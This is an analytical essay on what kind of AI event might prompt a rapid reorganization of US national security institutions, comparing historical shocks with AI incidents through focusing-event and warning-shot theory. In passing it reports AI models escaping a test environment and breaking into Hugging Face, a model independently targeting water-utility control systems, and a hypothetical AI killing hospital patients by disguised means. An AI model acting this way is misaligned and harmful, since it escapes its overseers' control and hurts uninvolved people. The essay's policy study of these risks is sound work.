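# What kind of AI event could trigger a rapid reorganization of national security institutions

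## What counts as a rapid reorganization, and what has triggered one

A security reorganization is a lasting redistribution of security powers, money and staff among government bodies. Several since the Second World War have given the United States the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a separate Air Force, NASA, the Department of Homeland Security and the office that now oversees American intelligence. Histories of these bodies usually begin with a shock: the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, or the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy now ask whether an event involving AI could trigger another reorganization. The candidates include an AI-enabled attack, a Chinese breakthrough in AI, and an AI system that takes consequential actions nobody authorized.

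Most official reactions to a shock fall well short of a reorganization. They fit on a scale of four steps, each usually harder to reverse than the one before:

1. An order to existing agencies. In August 2004 President George W. Bush signed four executive orders that went as far as intelligence reform could go without a new law, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *History*.
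2. A temporary task force. Several agencies lend people and money to a joint effort, and take them back when it ends.
3. A transfer of powers or money. One body loses a function and another gains it. In 1959 the Pentagon's research agency handed NASA a weather-satellite programme, one of the cases in DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*.
4. A new body created by statute. Congress writes the body into law, so that abolishing it takes another law. NASA began this way, with the Space Act of 1958, whose passage NASA's *65 Years Ago* traces.

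Only transfers and new statutory bodies count as reorganizations, because only they move power from one place to another. A bigger budget for an agency that already had the job does not count. In *During Disaster*, a study of how crises change policy, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note that much post-disaster legislation simply gives existing institutions more money.

The early history of the CIA illustrates how different a borrowed staff is from one established by law. President Harry Truman disbanded the wartime intelligence service in October 1945 and set up a small Central Intelligence Group the following January. By the CIA's own account, the group drew its people and funds from the departments whose work it had to coordinate, and its first director had no authority over budget or personnel. A congressional report later called the group's main mission "an exercise in futility".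 A more forceful second director won money and hiring powers, and the staff had grown to more than 1,800 by the end of 1946. The group still had little influence at the top of government, and it took legislation to create a permanent, independent agency.

That legislation was the National Security Act of 1947, which combined the two upper steps of the scale. It created the CIA and the National Security Council. It also moved the Army Air Forces' functions, property, personnel and records to a new Department of the Air Force over two years (U.S. Air Force, *The National Security Act of 1947*).

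A statute makes a body permanent but not necessarily strong. The intelligence reform act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence above the CIA and the other agencies. When Bush signed it, he called it "the most dramatic reform of our nation's intelligence capabilities" since 1947 (White House, *President Signs Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act*, 2004). In February 2008 Michael McConnell, who then held the job, described it more modestly to the Senate. He testified that the 1947 law had produced an "overseer" and the 2004 law a "coordinator" or "integrator", still well short of a director who could give orders, according to Laurie West Van Hook of the intelligence director's history staff. The scale therefore measures how firmly a change is anchored in law, not how much the new body can do.

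### From shock to law

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) is hard to place on the scale. It was a new body, but Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy created it by directive, not Congress by statute. DARPA's *ARPA is born* commemorates the directive, issued on 7 February 1958. The closest match is a transfer, since the directive put a single office in charge of research on space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel.

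The response to 11 September raises a different difficulty, which is what end date to use when measuring its speed. Bush put Tom Ridge in charge of a White House homeland security office eleven days after the attacks. The law creating the department that grew out of that office was signed fourteen months later, and the department opened only on 1 March 2003, according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *Homeland Security Act of 2002*. The table uses the date when the law or, for ARPA, the directive was signed.

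| Shock | What followed | Time from shock | Place on the scale | Source of the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | National Security Act, 26 July 1947 | 5 years 7 months | New statutory bodies, with transfers | U.S. Air Force |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | ARPA, 7 February 1958 | 4 months | Transfer, by directive | DARPA |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Space Act, 29 July 1958 | Just under 10 months | New statutory body | NASA |
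| 11 September 2001 | Homeland Security Act, 25 November 2002 | 14 months | New statutory body | Center for Homeland Defense and Security |
| 11 September 2001 | Intelligence reform act, 17 December 2004 | 3 years 3 months | New statutory body | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |

Across these five changes, "rapid" has meant anything from four months to more than five and a half years. The quickest was the one a cabinet secretary could order alone. Congress took almost ten months at its fastest, when a rival had satellites in orbit and both parties agreed. It can act faster when it doesn't restructure the government. In October 2001, for example, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the powers of existing investigators.

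The slower reorganizations look faster when measured from the official inquiry's report. Congress published its report on Pearl Harbor, with recommendations for coordinating intelligence, in the summer of 1946, according to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The National Security Act followed about a year later. The 9/11 Commission reported on 22 July 2004, nearly three years after the attacks, and the intelligence reform act followed in less than five months. According to Van Hook, the cabinet-level committee on national security met two days before the report came out and did not discuss intelligence reform. Four days after publication, it agreed that reform was necessary and that the administration would have to lead it. Some of the reform that a shock makes possible can evidently wait until someone with authority states what went wrong and what to change.

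Of the events in the table, Pearl Harbor has the weakest link to the reorganization that followed. By 1947 the country had fought and won a world war, and Truman was worried about the Soviet Union. The Truman Library Institute lists the failures of 1941 as one of several deficiencies that the war had exposed. If Pearl Harbor is excluded, the longest delay in the table falls to three years and three months.

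### Why some shocks lead to laws

The standard explanation for such delays comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* divides policymaking into three "streams" that run more or less independently. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as a theory of decisions under ambiguity, meaning that people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

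Kingdon's problem stream is the process by which a condition comes to count as something government must fix. Statistics, reports on how existing programmes are doing, or a crisis can bring this about. The policy stream consists of proposals. Specialists work on these for years, largely out of sight, and those that survive look feasible and acceptable to people with votes. The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. When a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens briefly and large change becomes possible.

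The streams need not run in textbook order. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts abruptly to another subject before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the problem becomes urgent. They add that many windows open but most close unused. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), one cost of badly managed agendas is that the window closes before a workable solution has enough evidence behind it.

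The intelligence reform act fits the theory closely. The proposal was decades old. A study commissioned by Congress had suggested something like it in 1955, a 1971 report had called for a "director of national intelligence" by name, and Van Hook counts about twenty commissions, committees and panels on the subject between 1947 and 2004. The problem came from the attacks and the failure to find the weapons that intelligence agencies had reported in Iraq. The politics came from a close presidential election, in which the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, endorsed all the commission's recommendations on the day they appeared and forced the Bush campaign to take a position. Even so, Van Hook writes, the act "almost never happened".

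Sputnik was an ambiguous trigger. It made action urgent, but the available proposals and the preferences of a few people in office determined what the government built. Senate hearings on a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union opened in November 1957 under Lyndon Johnson and heard 73 expert witnesses. By the end, according to NASA, Johnson no longer saw space only as a battlefield and had begun to see its scientific and commercial uses. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted a civilian agency, partly because rivalry among the armed services had already hurt efforts to launch a satellite. The launch of Sputnik led to a military research agency in February 1958 and a civilian space agency that July.

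The best evidence on the problem stream for AI comes from documents that predate ChatGPT and the AI incidents of recent years. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. The great majority of the events and statistics that officials cited in them concerned economic benefit or geopolitical competition, and very few concerned social or ethical harm. This suggests that US officials tended to interpret AI news as news about competitors well before such news was common.

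### Focusing events, warning shots and Sputnik moments

Kingdon called the push that a crisis gives to a problem a "focusing event", but used the term loosely to cover disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, argued in a 2018 workshop paper that this was too broad. Birkland had already offered a tighter, five-part definition in 1997, which DeLeo and colleagues call the gold standard among students of disaster policy.

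The event is sudden, so officials have not had long to prepare. They can also say that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which makes it easier to act without admitting fault. The event is relatively rare, unlike the accidents that a government counts every month. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so an event that hurts nobody can qualify. The actual or potential harm falls mainly on a definable place or community, which gives the problem identifiable victims. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials cannot deal with it quietly first.

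Birkland applied the word "potential" to the whole definition. An event may have all five elements and still change nothing, and nobody can be sure beforehand how much attention it will get. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that experience of the same problem has to accumulate first.

Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply the definition, as their treatment of COVID-19 shows. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that the pandemic does not qualify, because experts had expected something like it, it built up over weeks, and it struck everywhere. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, an article on the same body of theory, treats the pandemic as a prime example. The stricter reading is more useful for distinguishing between kinds of AI events, because much AI news also arrives gradually, as a series of slightly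 better test results. However, DeLeo and colleagues allow that indicators that accumulate fast enough, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can push an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster does.

People who write about AI often use "warning shot" and "Sputnik moment" interchangeably. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such events in the history of other technologies, criticises the inconsistent usage and lists competing definitions. One reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes people worry about worse ones. The more common and practical definition is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. An example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose physical harm AI Impacts rates as too small to measure. A Sputnik moment is a rival's public achievement that convinces a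 country it has fallen behind. The original Sputnik, a 184-pound sphere with no scientific instruments, alarmed Americans because of what the rocket that launched it implied about Soviet missiles.

"Focusing event" is the broadest of the three terms. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was a focusing event that broke a long deadlock in Congress over what became the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It wasn't a warning shot, because it was itself the disaster, or a Sputnik moment, because no rival had achieved anything. Warning shots and Sputnik moments often meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event too. A warning shot makes the technology look dangerous, so people naturally demand restraint, while a Sputnik moment makes it seem dangerous to have too little of the technology, so they demand speed. People could easily read an AI event both ways at once.

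### Five features, and a weakness in the method

Five features recur in explanations of why Pearl Harbor, Sputnik and 11 September had the effects they did. The first two, suddenness and visibility, come from Birkland's definition. The third is attribution to a foreign adversary, which means that the government and the public hold a particular outside enemy responsible. The fourth is a measurable gap with a rival, which people can express as a number or at least picture, as they did with missiles. The fifth is public fear, which makes an intelligence problem matter to voters.

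Sputnik had all five, though it was not entirely sudden, since both governments had announced in July 1955 that they planned to orbit a satellite. Pearl Harbor and 11 September had four, because neither attack exposed a gap in technology. This suggests that such a gap can help trigger a reorganization but isn't necessary.

The list is based on three shocks that are famous because reorganizations followed. Anyone who studies only those shocks will find features in common, whether or not those features helped cause the reorganizations. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome. The three shocks in the table are also too few to separate the effect of one feature from another, since five features that are each present or absent make 32 possible combinations.

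A proper test would include events that had the features but changed little. School shootings are sudden, visible and frightening, but DeLeo and colleagues use them as the standard example of events that attract attention but seldom change policy, because opposing sides fill the debate with rival accounts of the problem. The suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory implicated a foreign country and concerned millions of deaths. AI Impacts records that it led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research, but no significant change in policy. Some change in policy or practice followed in ten of the twelve cases in the AI Impacts catalogue, so it also leans toward successes.

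The test would also have to include reorganizations that happened without a shock of this kind. Van Hook's history of American intelligence describes several. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, and passed a foreign intelligence surveillance law in 1978, after investigations into the US government's own wrongdoing in spying at home. In 1996 it created an agency for maps and satellite imagery without an attack or a rival's success to prompt it.

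Even in the famous cases, the shock was not the only cause. The war in Iraq and an election also contributed to the act of 2004. ARPA was only partly a response to Sputnik, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, which also cites a recognized need to fund promising ideas that would take longer to develop. A longer interval between shock and law leaves more time for other causes, and in two of the table's five rows the interval is years long. The five features are best treated as hypotheses. An AI event with all of them would deserve close attention, but three successes are not enough to estimate the odds that Congress would act on it.

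## Suddenness and visibility

"Sudden" can mean fast or unexpected, and "visible" can mean seen by the public or only by officials. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were fast, unexpected and visible to everyone, so they do not help distinguish these meanings, and examples from AI are more useful.

Fast attacks are routine. The average organization faced 1,984 cyberattacks a week in the second quarter of 2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). An attack can be over in minutes, but security teams expect them, and neither the public nor officials notice most of them.

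A slow event can still be a surprise. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used the AI models Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The security firm Dragos reported in May that Claude also led a breach of a large water utility, where it identified the control systems as a target although the attackers had not been looking for them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay on why some AI incidents get noticed, describes the whole affair as badly under-reported.

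Officials may also watch a slow, familiar threat before the public hears of it. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon broke into the control systems of American power, water and communications networks. The Cipher Brief's *China's Gray War on America* recounts the public warning in early 2024, when the FBI director testified that the hackers were preparing to cause real-world harm.

Events visible only to the public are the hardest to find, since officials follow the news too. The nearest case is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, in September 2026. Coxon's post warning that AI could end humanity passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). No accident or attack was involved, and officials had heard the argument for years, so only the size of the audience was new.

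### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026 researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, drew up a list of what a warning shot would need in order to produce an effective response:

1. Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
2. Timely: it comes while there is still time to prevent something worse.
3. Visceral: it makes an impression, and people notice it.
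4. Sudden: the event, or the part of it that people feel, takes place over a short period, so that a society experiences a shared moment.
5. Unexpected: the audience had not already predicted it.
6. Attributed: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
7. Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
8. With a response available: well-placed advocates already have a workable policy to offer.

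Birkland's definition of a focusing event combines speed and surprise, but the list separates them. The same event can surprise some observers and not others. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face said the intrusion matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting" (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). Fifteen Republican state attorneys general called it "unprecedented and alarming". For a security reorganization, surprising people in office matters more than surprising specialists.

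The researchers wanted to predict restraint on AI, so their list is of limited use here. Sputnik would fail it because Americans responded by wanting more rockets. The backlash criterion is therefore unnecessary when the question is whether institutions will change at all. The researchers used the list to grade possible future events as pass, uncertain or fail, but they did not test it systematically against past shocks, so nobody knows which criteria matter most or whether an event must meet all of them. They concluded that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

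### How people get used to gradual change

Much of that pessimism comes from what the researchers call "frog boiling", after the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. People adjust to each small change and lose track of how much has changed in total.

Armed drones are one of the researchers' examples. Small drones have hunted individual people in Ukraine since 2024. Ukrainian forces also began using ground robots, first alongside infantry and then in assaults without any. Russian soldiers surrendered to machines, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position with unmanned platforms alone. Its defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 ground-robot missions in the first three months of that year. All of this would once have sounded like science fiction, but the press covered the robot assaults as defence-industry news. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional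 outrage but no lasting response. The researchers think armed machines putting down a crowd in a wealthy democracy could still cause a shock, but viewers will by then have seen years of similar footage.

Military targeting software has changed even more quietly. Work on the US military's Maven Smart System, which gathers sensor data and helps to find targets, began in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 American personnel now use it. Image-recognition models made targeting about ten times as fast, and language models then made it five times faster again. If the two gains multiply, targeting is now about fifty times as fast as it was, though no single release looked revolutionary. Classification hides much of the system from the public. Officials can see it, but they also get used to changes. Operators who distrust the software at first reportedly lose their doubts as they work with it.

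Psychologists have found a similar effect with climate change. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people felt more urgency when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown a temperature curve. A trend becomes something like an event when it crosses a line that people can picture. For AI, such a line might be the first cyberattack that a machine carries out from start to finish. On 1 July 2026, the security firm Sysdig reported a ransomware operation, which it called JadePuffer, that it believed to be the first such attack. Crossing a line has little effect if nobody with an audience points it out, and according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the news about JadePuffer barely got beyond a few specialist outlets.

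Slow change can also end abruptly. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a *Q&A* (2026), uses Ernest Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "gradually, and then suddenly", to describe how people might lose control of an advanced AI system. In that case the public would still be shocked, though perhaps too late to meet the "timely" criterion.

### The same harm in one day or over two years

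Suppose that criminals use AI to break into banks and impersonate customers, stealing $73 billion from 7.3 million American households. In one version the thefts all happen in a single day, and in the other they are spread over two years, averaging $100 million a day from 10,000 households. The victims, methods and total loss are the same in both. The table applies Birkland's five-part definition of a focusing event to each version.

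| Element of the definition | One day | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | No. Officials have months to prepare and cannot claim that nobody saw it coming |
| Rare | Yes | No. The thefts become a monthly statistic |
| Harmful | Yes | Yes |
| Concentrated on a definable place or community | Partly. The victims live all over the country but share a date and a cause | Barely. Most victims never learn that they belong to a group |
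| Public and policymakers learn of it together | Yes | No. Banks and regulators see the losses first |

Real cyberattacks already resemble the slow version. The World Economic Forum reports that weekly attacks per organization rose 58% over the two years to mid-2025. That averages a little under 2% a month, too little for any one month to stand out. The figure includes attacks that didn't use AI.

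The Mexican breach and the Hugging Face break-in offer a rough real-world comparison. The Mexican attacker took hundreds of millions of records over about three months, including those of taxpayers and victims of domestic violence, but Washington hardly reacted. The Hugging Face break-in lasted days and apparently did less damage. Yet on 3 August, 18 days after the company disclosed it, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing.

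The cases differed in more than pace. To Congress, the Mexican victims were foreigners, and OpenAI's models had found a previously unknown software flaw, which takes unusual skill. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* gives more weight to who reported each incident. OpenAI and Anthropic, which found similar incidents in its own records, made a point of saying that these events mattered. The details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security firms.

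A fast disaster can also be hard to recognize if it looks like a series of unrelated accidents. Critics who argue against counting on warning shots imagine an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients in many hospitals, by different means. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators connect the deaths, many people have accepted an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

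The single-day version is more likely to prompt legislation, but the two-year version could do so too. DeLeo and colleagues allow that indicators can have the same effect as a disaster if they rise fast enough, and two years of losses would give specialists time to prepare a proposal. Congress might then act after a theft no worse than the others.

### Shocks that only insiders know about

The staff of the company that built an AI system may see a danger from it before the public or officials do. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model that the company had not announced. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more powerful than its Claude Mythos 5 and no plans to release it.

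Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knows about the July break-in only because both companies chose to disclose it. No policy then in force on frontier model risks would have required them to tell the public, or even a government body. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement, but Hugging Face was the victim. A laboratory whose model misbehaved without harming anyone outside it would have less reason to report the incident.

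Companies also influence how the public understands their disclosures. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that the break-in was not a publicity stunt but argues that OpenAI used it to its advantage. The historian Lee Vinsel calls the wider pattern "criti-hype", in which warnings about a technology also advertise its power.

Officials who learn of an AI event could plausibly reorganize institutions even if the public does not know about it. Neil McElroy needed only a directive to set up ARPA. President Truman created the National Security Agency in October 1952 with a classified memorandum, replacing a weak joint codebreaking agency without any public outcry for the change. Secrecy can even help, because interest groups cannot organize against a change they have not heard about.

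The argument against a secret event triggering a reorganization is that officials who alone know of a danger can decide to live with it. For that reason, Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires that policymakers and the public learn of it at the same time. Agencies that stand to lose powers can resist in private, and members of Congress need a reason for a new law that they can give to voters. Good intelligence doesn't guarantee action either. American agencies correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and, unusually, said so in public, but The Cipher Brief judges that the policy response still fell short of the warning. A secret forecast would probably have moved governments even less.

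The first Soviet atomic test is hard to classify because the shock was secret at first and then public. The Soviet Union exploded the bomb on 29 August 1949 without announcing it, years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive debris. Scientists spent more than two weeks confirming its origin, and knowledge of the test stayed within a small circle of officials and scientists until Truman told the public on 23 September.

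What followed supports both sides. Officials debated building a hydrogen bomb largely behind closed doors, and in January 1950 Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on it. That spring a classified policy paper, NSC-68, urged a large military build-up. The public had little part in either. But both came after the announcement, when the public knew that the American monopoly was over. The money for the build-up came only after another highly visible event, North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950.

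Neither step was a reorganization, since one was an order to an existing agency and the other led to a bigger budget. Because Truman announced the test, nobody can know what the government would have done if it had stayed secret. Together with the origins of ARPA and the National Security Agency, the episode suggests that a secret shock can be enough to prompt orders and transfers, but that creating a new body by statute usually takes a public one.

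The Air Force could detect the test because it was already flying planes with filters to catch fallout. A model inside a company's data centre produces no fallout, so officials may depend on the company to find out about it.

### Attention without harm

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who campaigns on AI risk, argues in "Warning Shots: A Theory" that governments could act before an AI disaster, contrary to common belief. Krueger thinks people care about the danger but are not paying attention or do not understand it. Public statements by experts, or incidents that hurt few people, such as the Hugging Face break-in, could be enough to change that. The essay's new argument is that other disasters are a poor guide to how governments will respond to AI, because politicians could usually wait for those without risking their own lives. A single AI incident could kill everyone, so politicians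 who understand this should treat AI as they would a possible war. Krueger notes that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

The nuclear example only partly supports this. The United States set up the Manhattan Project based on a scientific forecast, but it did so in secret, during a world war, and to build the bomb. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, after Hiroshima had shown the world what the weapon did. One reader of Krueger's essay objected that most people form such beliefs emotionally and need something visceral, though a vivid fictional scenario might work as well as a real event.

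Coxon's resignation is better evidence that attention can grow without a disaster. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which Fortune calls nearly identical to Coxon's, drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post had more than 115 million, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The message had hardly changed, so the difference must come mostly from the audience and the timing. The Hugging Face break-in, less than two months before Coxon's post, may have made people more receptive, which would fit Krueger's view of what a less harmful incident can do.

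An audience of that size also changes what people know about one another. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a "fire alarm" is an event that makes it common knowledge that a technology threatens human survival, meaning that each person knows it and knows that the others do too. A senator who privately worries about AI risks less by speaking up once it is obvious that millions of voters have read the same warning. In the week of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

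But attention fades quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Anthropic's software to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages, but according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the urgency had gone within a month, and the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. After 11 September Congress took about ten weeks to create the Transportation Security Administration, far less than it had taken to create NASA. Even at that pace, if an AI event held the public's interest for only a few weeks, Congress would need a bill that was already nearly ready to pass to act in time.

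## Attribution to a foreign adversary

Official attribution can take longer than public attention lasts. Hackers disabled computers across Sony Pictures on 24 November 2014, and the FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, which was quick for a cyberattack. Attributing an AI event can involve up to three findings: that AI played a material role, that a particular group acted, and that a state was responsible. These findings rest on different evidence, and one can be true when the others are false.

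### How investigators assign blame

AI is materially involved if the event would not have happened without it, or would have done much less harm. The best evidence is usually in the records of the company that runs the model. Anthropic detected the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025 in mid-September by monitoring its own accounts, and announced it two months later. Traces on the victim's computers can also help. In the Mexican breach, the speed at which the attacker's code changed pointed to AI. But companies don't keep every conversation, an attacker can spread the work over several accounts and models, and a company may prefer to stay silent about misuse. If the attacker privately runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no company has any records.

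Security firms and intelligence agencies routinely identify the group behind an attack by comparing its code, servers, targets and working hours with those from earlier intrusions. To mislead them, hackers sometimes plant clues that point to somebody else.

A state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its control, according to a legal test that Sarah Kreps and Debak Das (2017) cite in *Warring from the virtual to the real*. Proof of control tends to come from spies or intercepted messages, and a government that has it must still decide whether to publish it. Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock (2026) explain in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* that many hold back because the evidence could draw attention to unfixed flaws or reveal how the victim detects intruders. They also distinguish uncertainty from deniability, since a country can deny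 ordering a particular attack by a militia even when everyone knows it pays that militia.

The SolarWinds intrusion shows how long these steps can take together. In March 2020 hackers began inserting malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network software, which many federal agencies used. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation on 13 December. On 5 January 2021, American security agencies called the hackers "likely Russian in origin". The White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April, four months after the exposure and more than a year after the first tainted updates.

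Officials also have to be believed. On 18 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia was pretty clearly behind the SolarWinds operation, and a day later President Donald Trump suggested that it might be China. After the Sony attack, some private researchers doubted the FBI and suspected a former employee. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) found in survey experiments that supporters of both parties responded much more favourably to independent experts' judgments about who was to blame than to those of the intelligence agencies. However, the company whose model did the damage often knows the most about AI's part in an event, and it is not independent.

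People can blame hackers for an attack that never happened. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes how a supposed major cyberattack on a Florida water plant turned out to be an employee's mistake.

### The case for needing an enemy

Many people who want a large national effort on AI assume that it will take a foreign adversary to bring one about. Their reasoning has four steps:

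1. Republicans and Democrats seldom agree on large changes to government, and a common enemy is one of the few things that unites them.
2. An enemy turns a problem into a matter for the military and intelligence agencies, which already have the staff and authority to act. Otherwise it goes to regulators and courts.
3. An enemy justifies heavy spending. It also justifies secrecy, since there has to be somebody to keep the secrets from.
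4. A rapid security reorganization needs political agreement, agencies to run it, money and some secrecy. It therefore needs an enemy.

The steps of the argument show that an enemy is useful, but the conclusion that one is necessary would hold only if nothing else could serve the same purpose.

The evidence is mixed on whether blaming a foreign adversary unites the parties. Trump's remark about China came after his own secretary of state had named Russia, and politicians argued over Russia's part in the 2016 election interference. Voters may be less divided than their leaders. Kreps and Das found that Democrats were more hostile to Russia than Republicans were, yet about a third of each group supported airstrikes after a Russian cyberattack. The parties may also agree without a foreign enemy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that political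 ideology made no difference to support for regulating AI, and that Americans preferred government to company control. But people across the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, which does not suggest support for mobilization.

The point about agencies is the strongest part of the argument, because American law restricts what the military and the intelligence services may do at home. But security officials can still address dangers that no foreign state created. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation (2025) told a Senate armed services subcommittee that a sufficiently autonomous AI system might count as an independent actor in world affairs. He urged the government to plan for a loss of control as well as for a Chinese lead. An AI system could perhaps take the place of a foreign enemy, though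 Congress has not yet treated one that way.

### Did every American mobilization have a rival?

Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the Hamiltonian Journal, makes a bolder version of the claim. It argues that every major public-private partnership in American history arose when a rival state of similar strength exposed a weakness in the country's technology or industry. The essay proposes a federally chartered AI consortium on this model, with China as the rival, and gives three cases.

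The United States has responded to foreign rivals before with new institutions, including the War Production Board, DARPA and SEMATECH. The War Production Board put business executives in charge of converting American factories to military production during the Second World War. DARPA was founded in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. SEMATECH was a consortium of fourteen American chip companies that formed in the 1980s after Japanese firms had taken the lead in semiconductor manufacturing. The companies paid half of its $200 million annual budget and the Pentagon paid the rest.

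These cases fit the claim less well than they seem to. Japan was an American ally, and its companies had gained their lead by selling chips. A Pentagon advisory board made this a security problem by warning about dependence on foreign chips in a war with the Soviet Union. So a government can treat an economic competitor as a threat without attributing any hostile act to it. Only DARPA counts as a security reorganization. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, and SEMATECH was an industry consortium that later chose to give up federal money.

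Some partnerships have also formed without a foreign rival. The essay praises the political staying power of the nineteenth century's railway grants, but Congress began subsidizing the transcontinental railway in 1862, during a civil war, and no foreign power had exposed a weakness in American railways. More recently, Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020, when the government started paying drug companies to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Regulators authorized the first one that December. Russia announced its own vaccine, Sputnik V, three months after the American programme had started. Pham could reply that a virus can prompt a partnership as well as an enemy can, which may be true but gives up the claim about rival states.

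Security reorganizations, which are different from public-private partnerships, can also happen without a foreign adversary to blame. After Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, a law enacted in October 2006 strengthened the Federal Emergency Management Agency and gave it back disaster preparedness responsibilities that the Department of Homeland Security had taken away.

In 2015, hackers stole data on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, including many who had applied for security clearances. The intelligence director called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration chose not to blame it formally. In January 2016 the White House announced a new bureau for background checks, with computer systems run by the Pentagon. The Pentagon took over the whole job in 2019, partly because of a large backlog of cases. The reorganization didn't require a formal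 accusation, but attribution may still have mattered because officials suspected an adversary throughout.

### Experiments on blame

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of naming an enemy by giving randomly chosen people slightly different accounts of the same attack. Most of them measure support for retaliation rather than support for a new agency.

Kreps and Das presented each of 2,000 people recruited online with one of sixteen scenarios of a Russian cyberattack. The attack either emptied bank accounts or caused nuclear meltdowns that killed Americans, and its scale was either smaller or larger. Intelligence officials said that Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and their assessment either had support from both parties or lacked it. Deaths raised support for airstrikes by about 32 percentage points. Bipartisan agreement on who was to blame raised support for sanctions,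 a counter-hack or airstrikes by about 6 points each. Greater certainty about Russia's involvement had no appreciable effect. Some of the effect attributed to deaths may reflect fear of radioactive contamination, which was also part of the deadly scenarios.

Researchers have found that public support for retaliation depends heavily on how certain the attribution is. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios, for example one in which intelligence agencies were 70% sure of China's guilt and another in which they were 40% sure of Britain's. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. According to Georgia Tech, the public needed certainty of about 60% to back a response, though the threshold varied with the suspect, and people gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. In *Responding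 to uncertainty* (2023), Hedgecock and Sukin varied an attack's means, damage, timing and certainty of attribution. They concluded that covertness, meaning how certain the attribution was and when it came, affected support for retaliation most.

These results may be compatible. In American intelligence guidance, "probably" means odds of roughly 55 to 80%. If the people in Kreps and Das's experiment understood the word that way, most were already near or above the 60% threshold, and hearing "almost certainly" added little. In that case, the politically important step is getting past reasonable doubt about a plausible suspect, which can happen well before a formal accusation.

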